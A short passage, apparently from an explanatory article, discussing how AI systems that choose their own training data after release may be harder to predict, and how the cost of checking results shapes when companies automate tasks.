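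Such a system's behaviour would also be harder to predict. A developer can examine a fixed model's data before training, but System M would choose much of its own data after release. According to the Indian Express, Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that systems that learn and adapt by themselves could behave unexpectedly.

If the gaps stay open and companies reorganise work around them, capability trends will be less useful for predicting AI's effects on society. A company might automate a task only when it finds a cheap way to check the results, years after models became good enough to do it. Cheaper checking could then change an industry within months, even if the models had hardly improved.
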